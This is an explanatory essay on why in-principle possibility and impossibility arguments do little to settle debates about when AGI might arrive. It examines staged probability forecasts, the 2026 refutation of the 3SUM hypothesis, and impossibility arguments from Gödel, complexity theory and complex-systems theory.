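# Why in-principle possibility arguments settle so little in debates about AI timing and risk

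## What is the difference between possible, impossible and soon?

Debates about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) concern whether machines can match or surpass human thinking, when they might do so, and how dangerous that would be. Much of the current argument is about language models, which are neural networks that learn from large amounts of text and often receive further training to reason and act. The two hypothetical kinds of AI discussed most are artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do nearly all the mental work people can do, and superintelligence, which would be much better than the best people at nearly all of that work.

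A predicted date for AGI means little unless the forecaster says which definition it uses, because definitions differ. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, OpenAI's contract with Microsoft reportedly defines AGI as a system that outperforms people at most economically valuable tasks and generates at least $100 billion in profit. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) uses the definition from a forecasting contest run by the foundation Open Philanthropy, which is roughly AI that can perform nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. A system that could perform those tasks, but only at much more than human cost, would meet a definition based on capability alone but not the contest's.

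People in these debates make three kinds of claim. Someone who makes an impossibility claim denies that a thing can happen, either with any machine at all or with one particular method; "no computer will ever match human intelligence" is an example. Someone who offers an existence proof points to an actual case, as when people argue that the human brain is a physical object that thinks, so a physical object can think. A rate claim is about speed or dates. One example is the research group Epoch AI's estimate that global AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, which appears among the data behind 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*. (Epoch AI's October 2026 figure, for the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter, was nine months.)

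People usually use existence proofs, and impossibility claims about all machines, to support in-principle claims, which are about what the laws of logic, mathematics or physics allow. In-principle claims don't specify when something would happen or what it would cost. A rate claim includes a date, which in-principle arguments can't establish.

### The steps between possible and soon

Even if physics allows AGI, several other things must be true for anyone to have it by, say, 2035, and the evidence for them comes from quite different sources.

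The work has to be computable, which means that some program could do it in a finite number of steps. Theorems are almost the only evidence on this. The work also has to be computable fast enough. A program that searched every line of play in chess to the end would play perfectly, but no computer could finish the search. Evidence about speed comes from complexity theory, the study of how many steps problems need, but it has to be interpreted with care. Chess programs beat every human player without playing perfectly, so the difficulty of perfect play was a poor guide to the difficulty of playing well enough to win.

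Even if AGI is possible in principle, somebody still needs a method for building it. The evidence here is what existing methods have achieved and whether they improve with more data and computing power. In the forum discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, one participant imagined processors that perform 10⁵⁰ operations a second, and guessed that a training run on them would yield AGI with about 80% probability using the algorithms of 2023, and about 50% using those of 2013. The same participant noted that such processors are physically impossible. So someone can be fairly sure that a method would work with enough computing power and still know very little about when AGI will arrive.

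The next question is cost, and prices are the evidence for it. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set their threshold at $25 an hour for the equivalent of one human worker. They wrote that to meet it, better software and hardware would together have to beat the cost efficiency of 2023 computing, the efficiency of the human brain, or both, by a factor of at least 100,000. Someone also has to make the attempt, which depends on budgets, laws and the decisions of a fairly small number of companies and governments, so even a technology that works and would be profitable can go years without a buyer.

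Finally, the work has to finish by the date. To judge whether it will, it helps to know how long comparable projects took and which stages more money can't speed up. Ted Sanders, a research engineer at OpenAI, gave an example in the forum discussion. If developers don't reach AGI until 2038, they have only a few years before 2043 to train it in nearly every human job, and any training that depends on slow interaction with the real world may not finish in time.

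### What each kind of claim does to a forecast

A little arithmetic shows how much work each kind of claim can do. Call AGI feasible if some machine that people could build would run it at a usable speed. The chance that it arrives by a date is then

P(arrives by the date) = P(feasible) × P(arrives by the date, if feasible).

Suppose a forecaster gives a 90% probability that AGI is feasible and a 20% probability that it arrives by 2035 if it is feasible. The forecaster's overall probability of AGI by 2035 is then 0.90 × 0.20, or 18%. The table changes one input at a time.

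| What the forecaster learns | Feasible | By 2035, if feasible | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 0.90 | 0.20 | 18% |
| AGI is certainly feasible | 1.00 | 0.20 | 20% |
| Progress is much faster than it seemed | 0.90 | 0.60 | 54% |
| An impossibility proof, trusted at 95% | 0.045 | 0.20 | 0.9% |
| An impossibility proof, trusted at 5% | 0.855 | 0.20 | 17% |

A perfect argument for feasibility raises the forecast by only two percentage points, from 18% to 20%, because the forecaster already gave feasibility a probability of 0.90. News about speed raises it by 36 points. A sceptic who gives feasibility only 0.10 starts with a forecast of 2%, and the same argument would raise it tenfold, to 20%. Possibility arguments therefore matter a great deal to people who doubt feasibility, but most people who now dispute dates don't doubt it.

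Unlike a possibility argument, a sound impossibility proof that covers every machine takes the forecast to zero whatever the second number is, so the only remaining question is how far to trust the proof. The last two rows assume that if the proof fails, the forecaster goes back to 18%. Trusting the proof at 95% therefore lowers the forecast to 0.9%, while trusting it at 5% lowers it only to 17.1%. The forecaster has to trust both that the reasoning is valid and that its assumptions fit the machines people actually build, so a flawless theorem about the wrong kind of machine deserves very little trust.

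The table assumes that proof of feasibility leaves the second number unchanged. This is right for an abstract argument but often wrong for a working demonstration, which also shows what the thing cost, how long it took and which parts were hard. If a prototype made feasibility certain and also raised the second number from 0.20 to 0.40, the forecast would rise to 40%, and nearly all of the gain would come from what the prototype revealed about difficulty. A demonstration can also lower the second number, for example if it took ten years and a national budget.

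### The fall of the 3SUM hypothesis

A recent case from mathematics includes all of these elements, with exact numbers. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps. Over decades, researchers reduced that only by factors that grow with the logarithm of n, and many came to assume that nobody could do fundamentally better. The 3SUM hypothesis made this assumption precise by stating that no algorithm has an exponent below 2 by any fixed amount.

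The hypothesis was an unproven impossibility claim that rested on a long record of failed attempts to disprove it. It became a foundation of fine-grained complexity, the branch of computer science that studies exactly how fast algorithms for particular problems can be. As late as February 2026, in *Preprocessed 3SUM for Unknown Universes with Subquadratic Space*, Kirkpatrick, Kuszmaul and colleagues (2026), including Virginia Vassilevska Williams of MIT, described the hypothesis as central to the field and wrote of a "long-standing barrier".

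In October 2026 Vassilevska Williams helped refute the conjecture that 3SUM cannot be solved in n^c steps for any c below 2. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gives an algorithm that solves 3SUM for whole numbers of moderate size in about n^1.9992 steps. Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, discovered the algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams then simplified, strengthened and extended it. Claude also verified the main results in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

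Researchers had long known how to convert 3SUM into a problem about networks, in which one has to decide for every link whether it belongs to a triangle. A fast method for triangles would therefore give a fast method for 3SUM, and since nobody believed in a fast method for 3SUM, they took the conversion as evidence that the triangle problem was hard. Alman and Vassilevska Williams report that many came to regard it as one of the most reliably hard problems in the field. The hypothesis fell because the same conversion also turns a faster triangle algorithm into a faster 3SUM algorithm. The new algorithm speeds up a lopsided version of the triangle problem by adapting an old method of matrix multiplication to skip unneeded operations, and the existing conversions carry the gain back to 3SUM and to many other problems. Earlier attempts at similar approaches, built on different algebraic identities,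 had failed.

Mathematicians had proved that 3SUM requires about n² steps for any algorithm that examines its input only by testing the sign of simple combinations of three numbers at a time. Those proofs still hold. They don't cover the new algorithm, which scrambles the numbers into a network and counts triangles with matrix multiplication. The new algorithm refutes only the broader claim, which was never proved, that every algorithm needs about n² steps.

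This is a large result in principle, but for now the practical gain is tiny. With a billion inputs, n² is 10¹⁸ steps and n^1.9992 is about 9.84 × 10¹⁷, a saving of 1.6% before counting the constant factors that both figures leave out. Halving the work would take a list of roughly 10³⁷⁶ numbers, while the observable universe holds about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The older logarithmic savings, which the hypothesis had always permitted, are larger at any realistic size, since the logarithm of a billion (to base 2) is about 30. Later work may well lower the exponent, but someone who asked in September 2026 whether 3SUM software would soon run much faster would have learned almost nothing from being told, correctly, that the hypothesis was false.

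### Ten steps to 0.4%

The two-factor formula lumps method, cost, effort and timing into its second number. A forecaster can split that number further with the chain rule of probability. For three events it reads

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B, if A) × P(C, if A and B),

and it extends to any number of events. As mathematics it is beyond dispute. The difficulty lies in choosing the events and in estimating each one in a world where all the earlier ones have already happened.

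Allyn-Feuer and Sanders applied the rule to AGI by 2043, under the contest's strict definition. They state that AGI is possible, so the first number in the earlier formula is about 1 and their forecast depends entirely on the second. They estimated a probability for each of ten steps, and the right-hand column shows the running product.

| Step | Chance, given the earlier steps | Running product |
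|---|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| A way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| Massive growth in chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.74% |
| No derailment by AI-caused delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.47% |
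| No derailment by pandemic | 90% | 0.42% |
| No derailment by severe depression | 95% | 0.40% |

No single entry is outlandish, and the result is one chance in 250. The authors saw the danger in this and wrote that any framework which multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". Ten steps at 80% each already come to 11%. (The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe has the same structure.)

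Allyn-Feuer and Sanders warned of two errors. A forecaster may overlook parallel paths and so treat an avoidable step as necessary. Or the forecaster may use unconditional probabilities, judging a late step by how likely it looks today instead of how likely it would be if the earlier steps had succeeded. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders believed they had avoided both errors. They kept the steps generic and deliberately raised some of their estimates. Their 46% for chips and power, for example, is well above what they would have given without assuming a world on its way to AGI.

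Critics were not satisfied. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier named the pattern the multiple-stage fallacy, arguing that even people who know they should condition on earlier stages rarely adjust their picture of the world enough when they try. Jeff Kaufman, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, thought the label premature because Yudkowsky had drawn it from only two examples. One was the statistician Nate Silver's staged forecast of Donald Trump's chances of the Republican nomination, which turned out badly. The other was Kaufman's own estimate for cryonics, which nobody can check yet. Kaufman seems right that two cases are too few to show that the method usually misleads, though they do not show that it works either.

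The longest objection came from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who argued that the estimate was needlessly conjunctive: it required success at every step, even though strength in one place could make up for weakness in another. Better algorithms need fewer chips, for example, and a capable enough AI can manage with clumsy robots. Christiano compared the method to estimating the chance that the sum of five normally distributed quantities will exceed its average by requiring each quantity to exceed its own average, which gives 1 in 32 instead of the correct 1 in 2.

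Sanders replied that the comparison failed because the ten numbers were conditional. Christiano answered that conditioning does not help, and Christiano has the stronger argument here. If the five quantities are independent, learning that the first came out high does not change the probability that the second will, so the product of the conditional probabilities is still 1 in 32. The multiplication is correct, but it is a mistake to suppose that all five must come out high.

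Whether Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made that mistake depends on what their steps mean, which the two sides never quite settled. Christiano asked whether the 60% in the first step was the chance of having algorithms that would work with unlimited computing power or with a realistic amount. Sanders said a realistic amount, but then the first step already includes part of the third, which is about cost. The step about war was also ambiguous. Christiano pointed out that a war over Taiwan would make AGI harder to build but not impossible. Sanders agreed, and explained that the 70% was the chance that no war delays AGI past 2043, which already allows for wars that do little harm. Christiano thought this made the 70% a correction for one thing that lengthens timelines, and that a fair list would also have corrected for things that shorten them. When asked to give numbers for the same ten steps, Christiano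 declined, saying the steps were too vague.

Both did agree that the main question whose answer would change their minds was how fast AI will improve AI. If AI speeds up research a great deal, one success drives the others, so the ten steps are no longer separate hurdles. The chain looks much more reasonable if the speedup is modest.

*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* describes the opposite error, in which a long list of alternative routes to an outcome inflates its probability because the writer slightly overestimates each one. Ten independent routes at 10% each give a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. People seldom write out this calculation. They say the case is disjunctive and leave the reader with the impression that the outcome is likely.

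The first two steps look easier than they did three years ago. In 2023 Sanders thought it was clear that the algorithms and data for AGI did not yet exist, and Christiano wasn't sure even of that. Since then a language model has found an algorithm that overturned a central assumption of a mature field. This is some evidence about the first step, stronger evidence about AI's ability to do research, and weaker evidence about the second step. On the second step, Sanders worried about learning in the physical world, where simulations are imperfect and feedback is hard to get. His example was self-driving cars, which were learning more slowly than human teenagers. Success in mathematics mostly doesn't address that worry, because feedback from a proof checker is instant and easy to get. But Sanders had also described a way around the problem, in which AI first becomes excellent at AI research and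 then applies that skill to everything else, and the first half of that route is now less speculative. Christiano's own forecast about cars, which gave human-level self-driving within ten years a probability well over 50% and perhaps 80%, runs until 2033.

Setting the first step to 100% raises the forecast from 0.4% to 0.67%, and setting the second to 100% as well raises it to 1.7%. The forecast passes 10% only when the third step, the $25 hour, is also certain. Christiano doubted the estimate for that step most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had relied on comparisons with the computing power of the brain, and Christiano argued that such comparisons were already wrong by orders of magnitude for vision and motor control, where machines did well with far less computing than the brain figures implied.

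## Has anyone proved that no computer can match human intelligence?

Nobody has produced a sound proof that no machine could ever match human intelligence. Several people claim to have one, or come close to claiming it, but their arguments fail at different points.

In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (2026), Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, sorts the main arguments by what machines supposedly can't do. The paper deals mostly with objections to language models, but some of them are older than language models and apply to computers in general.

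| Kind of objection | What the objector claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uncomputable | No program could do it, even with unlimited time | Gödel's theorem limits machines but not people |
| Intractable | Programs for it exist, but all of them take far too long | Working out what each new event changes takes too many steps |
| Unlearnable | A fast program exists, but no machine could find it from a feasible amount of data | Text alone can't teach a machine how the world works |
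| Not representable | This type of machine can't hold the right program | A neural network with a single layer can't compute some simple functions |
| Category error | Thinking isn't computation at all | Text without contact with the world can't convey meaning |

Guerzhoy finds that a surprisingly large number of objections are claims of unlearnability, even when their wording suggests something stronger. Large enough neural networks can represent an enormous range of rules, so someone who says that a network lacks a certain mechanism is usually best understood as saying that it couldn't learn the mechanism. The finding partly follows from this interpretation, which Guerzhoy states openly. It still matters, because unlearnability is a much weaker claim than uncomputability. What a machine can learn depends on its data, design and training, all of which people can change.

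The "intractable" example comes from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who argued that thinking requires solving the frame problem, which is roughly how to work out what an event changes and what it leaves unchanged. The problem is intractable in its general form. But as Guerzhoy points out, Fodor never claimed that people always solve it exactly. An impossibility argument has to rule out machines without also ruling out people, which is difficult for most of the arguments to do.

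### Gödel's theorem

In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved a limit on formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules from which a machine could derive theorems. Let F be any formal system that can express basic arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its negation. Gödel showed how to write a sentence G about numbers that amounts to "F does not prove G". If F proved G, it would also prove that a proof of G exists, which G denies, so F would contradict itself. A consistent F therefore never proves G, which means that G is true.

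The philosopher J. R. Lucas turned this into an argument about minds in 1961. A computer that outputs mathematical truths follows fixed rules, so its outputs are the theorems of some formal system F. If F is consistent, the computer can never output the corresponding G. A person who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that G is true, so the person can do something the computer can't. Lucas applied the same reasoning to every other computer and concluded that none is equivalent to a human mind. The physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument further and concluded that the brain must use physics that no ordinary computer can reproduce.

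The philosopher Hilary Putnam had already published the main reply in 1960. The person has shown only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and the computer can prove that too. To drop the "if", the person has to know that F is consistent. But F here is a system that matches everything a human mathematician could ever come to assert, and nobody could write that system down, let alone check it for contradictions. Gödel also proved that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so if people are such systems, they are in the same position as the computer. Mathematicians have also been wrong about consistency before. Gottlob Frege spent years building a foundation for arithmetic on axioms that seemed obvious, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell wrote to him that they led to a contradiction.

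Lucas answered that people who notice a contradiction give up one of the beliefs behind it, while an inconsistent machine would go on to prove anything. A simple theorem prover would do that, but a programmer can write a program that makes mistakes, notices them and revises its beliefs. Gödel's theorem doesn't stop such a program from being as good at mathematics as a person. Even a successful version of the argument would have little bearing on AGI as forecasters define it, because hardly any valuable work involves proving one's own Gödel sentence.

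### Learning from human behaviour

A more recent argument uses complexity theory. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept that thinking is a form of computation, and therefore that a program with human-level cognition exists in the mathematical sense. They try to prove that nobody could find such a program by machine learning in a realistic time.

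They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can collect as many examples of human behaviour as she likes. Each example pairs a situation s, written as a string of n bits, with something a person might do in that situation. The data contain no errors, and Ingenia may use any learning method, including methods nobody has invented yet. For each situation, B is the set of all possible behaviours and B_s is the smaller set of behaviours a human might show, so a random guess is right with probability |B_s|/|B|. Ingenia has to find a program A, no longer than K bits, for which

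Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n).

Here ε(n) is a margin over chance. It can be small and can shrink as situations get more complex, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of n. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, but the same limit applies to how fast her chance of success can shrink. This bar is very low. If each situation allows two behaviours and only one is human, a program that is right 50.1% of the time passes.

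To show that even this is too hard, van Rooij and colleagues use a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives examples, each a string of bits with a yes-or-no label, and a promise that either some fast program of limited size predicts every label correctly or no program of that size does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to say which is true. The puzzle is NP-hard, which follows from a theorem in Hirahara (2022), *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*.

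P is the class of problems that are quick to solve, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check in the same sense, as with a completed sudoku. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a quick method for solving one would give quick methods for solving everything in NP. Most experts believe that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it.

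Suppose that Ingenia has a quick learning method that works. She can apply it to the puzzle by treating the strings as situations and the labels as human behaviour. She tests the resulting program on fresh examples, repeats the process many times and keeps the best program. That program will very probably beat chance if a perfect program exists, and it won't if no program can. She can therefore tell from its score which case holds, which means she has quickly solved an NP-hard problem. Because her procedure uses random samples, the proof needs a slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, namely that quick randomised methods can't solve every problem in NP. Experts widely believe that too, and if it's true, Ingenia's method can't exist.

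Van Rooij and colleagues call this the Ingenia Theorem. They conclude that AI systems built in the next few decades are astronomically unlikely to resemble a human mind and are at best "decoys". Since Ingenia had perfect data and a free choice of methods, they argue that real engineers face a problem at least as hard as hers. They also argue that engineers can't avoid the theorem by building one mental ability at a time, because a quick way to make the pieces and join them would be a quick way to solve the whole problem.

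The mistake is in the step where the puzzle's examples stand in for human behaviour. Guerzhoy (2024) points out in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that a method could learn very well from human behaviour and fail completely on the puzzle's strings, without any contradiction. The proof works only if Ingenia's method has to succeed on every source of data that a computer could sample efficiently, but then the theorem is about learning in general rather than learning from people.

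Guerzhoy illustrates this by replacing human behaviour in the proof with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The same steps then lead to the conclusion that no quick method can learn to classify the photographs, yet a neural network learned to do so in 2012. Using labels for dark and bright pictures instead would "prove" that no computer can learn to tell them apart.

What van Rooij and colleagues have is a proof of worst-case hardness, which shows that some instances of a problem take too long to solve. Such a proof leaves open how hard the typical instance is, or the one that somebody actually needs to solve. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a list of places, is NP-hard, yet in 2006 a team found the provably shortest route for a case with 85,900 stops. Human behaviour is one instance of Ingenia's learning problem, and nobody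 has shown that it's one of the hard ones. (Guerzhoy adds that nobody has shown it to be one of the easy ones either.)

Human behaviour may well be easier to learn than the worst case, because it is highly structured. People mostly speak in grammatical sentences, and when they play chess they mostly make legal moves. A learner whose design suits the structure of its data can do well on that data even if it would fail on arbitrary strings. The network that learned ImageNet, for example, looked for the same small patterns in every part of a picture, which suits photographs. For the same reason, the difficulty of Ingenia's task doesn't set a lower limit on the difficulty of a real engineer's. Her task is easier in some ways, but it may be much harder in another, because her method has to cope with any source of data, however strange, and not just with people.

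A detailed reply from van Rooij's group is hard to find. According to Guerzhoy, van Rooij has stressed that the proof covers only data that an efficient process could generate, not all conceivable data. This brings the theorem closer to people, whose brains are presumably efficient processes. The restriction is also more substantial than it sounds. Blanc, Koch and colleagues have described a learning task that requires exponentially many examples if the data can come from anywhere, but that a quick method can learn if an efficient process generates the data. The hardness that van Rooij and colleagues rely on survives this restriction, which counts in their favour. But if this restriction can make one infeasible task easy, restricting the data further, to what people actually do, might make another easy too. An efficient program can produce encrypted text that no feasible learner could predict,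 but human behaviour mostly isn't like encrypted text.

Some human behavior might be hard to learn, since a person can work through a cipher with pen and paper. Guerzhoy considers repairing the proof this way but sees two problems. If the data include the person's intermediate steps, the cipher may become much easier to learn. If the data leave out a secret key, no learner can predict the result, but that is no more interesting than a machine's failure to guess someone's password.

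NP-hardness also concerns how difficulty grows as n increases without limit, and it doesn't give a value of n at which a problem becomes impractical to solve. Van Rooij and colleagues nevertheless infer that existing AI systems must already fail Ingenia's test, and that anyone who finds a system very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough. Strict tests do expose many differences between machines and people, but Ingenia's test requires only slightly better than chance performance, and language models predict the next word a person wrote far better than that. In a 2026 article for psychologists, *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, van Rooij and Guest still call AI systems decoys and hold that they can't scale up to human-level cognition.

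### Complex systems and a losing gamble

In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (October 2026), Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith hold that it is mathematically impossible for any machine to achieve AGI. They published an earlier work on the subject, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, in 2022.

Landgrebe and Smith's argument is about mathematical models, not the speed of computers. Computers run algorithms, which implement mathematical models, so a computer can reproduce a system's behaviour only if an adequate model of that system is available. Human beings and their surroundings are complex systems, which for Landgrebe and Smith means, among other things, that they evolve, depend on context and never settle into a fixed range of possible states. Mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes, so Landgrebe and Smith conclude that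 no computer will ever do what a human being does.

The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic, roughly, if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters, in which a fair coin decides each round whether a player's money is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6. The average across players grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But the money of a single player who wins as often as they lose shrinks by about 5% a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. If many players start with $100 each and play 100 rounds, a few extremely lucky ones raise the expected average to about $13,150, while the typical player has 52 cents left.

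They argue that machine learning depends on a kind of regularity that complex systems lack. Training reduces a program's average error on past examples. The error is mathematically guaranteed to stay low on new examples, but only if these come from the same distribution as the old ones. Human life keeps producing situations unlike earlier ones, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

This is true, but a program without a guarantee can still work. The gamble is also an awkward example, because it's non-ergodic and yet a very simple program can model it perfectly. Landgrebe and Smith say themselves that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems. But then non-ergodicity alone doesn't make a system impossible to model, and they offer no theorem about what else does. Models also don't have to predict exactly. In *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?* (2026), the complexity theorist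 Lance Fortnow argues that even when data come from a process too complicated to compute with directly, a machine learning model can manage that complexity by using a simpler, computable probability distribution.

People face the same difficulty. Landgrebe and Smith define intelligence as the human brain's ability to respond well to non-ergodic processes without preparation. They are also strict materialists, so they regard the brain as a physical system. By their account, then, a physical system can act sensibly in a non-ergodic world without anyone having a complete mathematical model of that world. They need to explain why only living things could do so. They also predict that machines won't be able to cope with sequences absent from their training material. Claude's new 3SUM algorithm, which became public the same month, appears to be evidence against this.

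In much of the October paper, Landgrebe and Smith answer two arguments for the possibility of AGI. The rest is about flaws in benchmarks, which they agree can't show that AGI is impossible. One of the two arguments relies on the universal approximation theorems, which show that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as desired. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorems don't show that training will ever find the right network, that they cover only a fixed range of inputs, and that they assume there is a stable function to approximate. The first point is certainly correct, and it is a mistake to infer from the theorems that AGI is coming. But in making that point, Landgrebe and Smith accept that the capacity to represent things isn't the bottleneck, so their own argument also depends on what machines can learn, as Guerzhoy's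 finding would suggest.

The other argument starts from the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985. According to this principle, a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. The brain is a physical system, and quantum mechanics describes how an isolated system changes over a time t with the operator

U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ),

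where H represents the energy of the system and ħ is a constant of nature. So a quantum computer could in principle simulate a brain.

Landgrebe and Smith object that the principle is a conjecture and that nobody could ever find H and the starting state for the roughly 10²⁶ particles of a brain and its surroundings. They also argue that even an exact simulation would reproduce only one possible course of events and wouldn't predict an open environment. The difficulty of finding H and the starting state is a very good reason not to try to build AGI this way. But the principle only concerns what is possible in principle, and on that question Landgrebe and Smith concede a lot. They say they don't claim a complex system's dynamics are "uncomputable once known", only that nobody can obtain the models. Nor does a simulated brain need to predict an open environment, because a human being is also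 just one course of events. It could do a person's job by responding sensibly to whatever happened.

William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher who worked at the same university as Smith, had made a related criticism of the book. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, separates two meanings of "cannot". It can mean that nobody knows a way to model complex systems, or that there can't be a way. Landgrebe and Smith assert the second but argue for the first. In their book, they compare the impossibility of AGI with the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can answer this correctly in every case, because such a program would lead to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith have no comparable proof. Rapaport collects passages in which they write of "existing" mathematics or "known" types of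 model, which leave room for types nobody has discovered yet. To rule those out, they cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who doubted that the necessary mathematics would ever arrive. Rapaport replies that people long ago couldn't have imagined calculus either. The 2026 paper doesn't rule them out, since it says only that its authors "do not think" the human mind can create such mathematics.

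### Does a machine have to model a brain?

Landgrebe and Smith's book also relies on the premise that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software. If this is false, most of what they say about the difficulty of modelling brains is irrelevant to AGI.

Rapaport distinguishes emulation from simulation. One system simulates another's performance of a task if it produces the same outputs from the same inputs, by whatever method. It emulates the other system if it also goes through the same steps. A pocket calculator simulates a person doing long division but doesn't emulate one. Rapaport argues that most AI researchers need only simulation, and often only an approximate kind. There is also no generic human brain to copy, because people vary widely. A machine has human-level intelligence if it falls within the human range.

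Landgrebe and Smith also set a standard that human drivers don't meet. They write that self-driving cars need the sort of reliability that a mathematical proof can provide. Rapaport suggests comparing the number of serious accidents instead. Landgrebe and Smith also count steam engines as complex systems, yet engineers built them without a complete model of one.

The difference between copying people and matching their abilities matters for van Rooij and colleagues too. They require behaviour that a human might show, though not a model of the brain. A chess program could fail Ingenia's test by playing so well that it finds moves no human would consider. Machines can also learn from things other than examples of human behaviour. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from the rules and from games against itself, without seeing any human games. So the Ingenia Theorem could be sound, and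 could apply to human behaviour, without ruling out a machine that does nearly all the work people do.

Some work, such as negotiation and psychotherapy, may depend on a close understanding of particular people, and partial models of those people could be inadequate for it. But how good a partial model has to be is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs a great deal between jobs.

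### If minds are so hard to make, how did evolution do it?

Guerzhoy (2026) poses a dilemma for anyone who thinks that minds are physical but that no physical process could produce them efficiently. Evolution was a physical process, and it produced human beings. If producing beings with human-level language is intractable when P ≠ NP, then it seems that either P = NP, and the problem isn't intractable, or evolution succeeded through exponentially unlikely luck. (Observers would exist only where the luck had held, so their existence is a biased sample.) Guerzhoy would sooner doubt that P and NP are different, as a minority of experts do, than believe in luck on that scale.

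The dilemma is a good answer to sweeping claims that minds are too hard for any physical process to produce. It doesn't refute van Rooij and colleagues, because evolution didn't solve Ingenia's problem. There were no humans to imitate, and evolution selected for survival and reproduction. Van Rooij and colleagues can consistently say that natural selection produced a mind and that machine learning from human examples won't. But their abstract says roughly that creating human-level minds is intractable in general, which they can't consistently claim if natural selection produced one.

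The two possibilities may not be the only ones. The P versus NP question concerns how difficulty grows as problems get larger without limit, while evolution had to succeed only once, at one size, with a whole planet and billions of years. A search could be feasible for the Earth but require far more resources than any company has, with no consequences for P versus NP and no miracle. Someone who agrees with Penrose could also say that brains use physics that ordinary computers can't simulate. So the dilemma doesn't show that engineers have the resources to repeat what evolution did.

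### What a sound proof would need

Some impossibility proofs about learning machines are sound. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published proofs that a perceptron, a neural network with a single trainable layer, can't represent certain functions. The best-known example is the rule that outputs yes when exactly one of two inputs is on. These proofs are correct because they specify both the machine and the function exactly, but they are narrow, since a network with one more layer can easily represent the rule. The proofs that 3SUM needs about n² steps are also exact and narrow, because they cover only one restricted kind of algorithm.

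A proof that no computer can match human intelligence would need an exact definition of the ability in question, and nobody has one. Van Rooij and colleagues describe human behaviour in words, but their mathematics requires only that the data come from an efficient source. The proof would also have to show that computers cannot match this particular ability, not just that it belongs to a large class of abilities, some of which they cannot match. If the proof relied on an unproven assumption such as P ≠ NP, its conclusion would be no more certain than that assumption.

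Such a proof would also have to cover every design and every source of training, including learners whose built-in assumptions happen to suit the task. If the difficulty were computing time, the proof would need actual numbers, because a problem can become intractable as it grows but still be manageable at the size people care about. And since people have the ability, the proof would have to identify something that brains have and machines can't have. Penrose tries to do this with new physics. Landgrebe and Smith rule out anything non-physical, which leaves them without an obvious candidate.

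The lack of an exact definition is also as much of a problem for anyone trying to prove that human-level AI is possible. Guerzhoy expects that if anyone ever demonstrates a system with human-level language, they will do so before anyone formally proves that the system is human-level or that such a system could exist.

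## What has become of claims that current AI methods cannot do a given task?

Most sceptics about today's AI claim that one method can't do one task, not that no machine could ever match people. They might claim, for example, that a program trained only on text can't do arithmetic. Anyone can test such a claim by building the system and running it. One success refutes the claim. Failures support it, but the next version might succeed, so only a theorem can show that a method will never work.

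The result also depends on what counts as the method. A language model may fail at a task when it answers in one go but succeed when it has a program to check its work.

### A correct theorem about small networks

In 1969, Minsky and Papert proved limits on perceptrons in which a layer of fixed detectors, each connected to some of the points in a picture, fed a trainable layer. Such a machine can't tell whether the number of lit points is odd or even unless at least one detector is connected to every point. To judge whether a figure is in one piece, the detectors need more and more connections as the picture grows. These limits were a problem for engineers, who wanted cheap detectors that each covered a small area.

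Many readers took the proofs to mean that neural networks in general were a dead end, and Minsky and Papert encouraged this. In a 1971 report for funding agencies, they wrote that almost nothing was known about networks with additional layers, but that they believed such a network "can do little more than can a low order perceptron". In 1986 David Rumelhart and colleagues reported that they had trained networks with several layers and overcome the problems in the book. Minsky and Papert replied in a new edition in 1988 that networks trained by gradient descent would fail to scale up. Today's language models are enormous networks trained by this method, which repeatedly adjusts every connection slightly to reduce the error.

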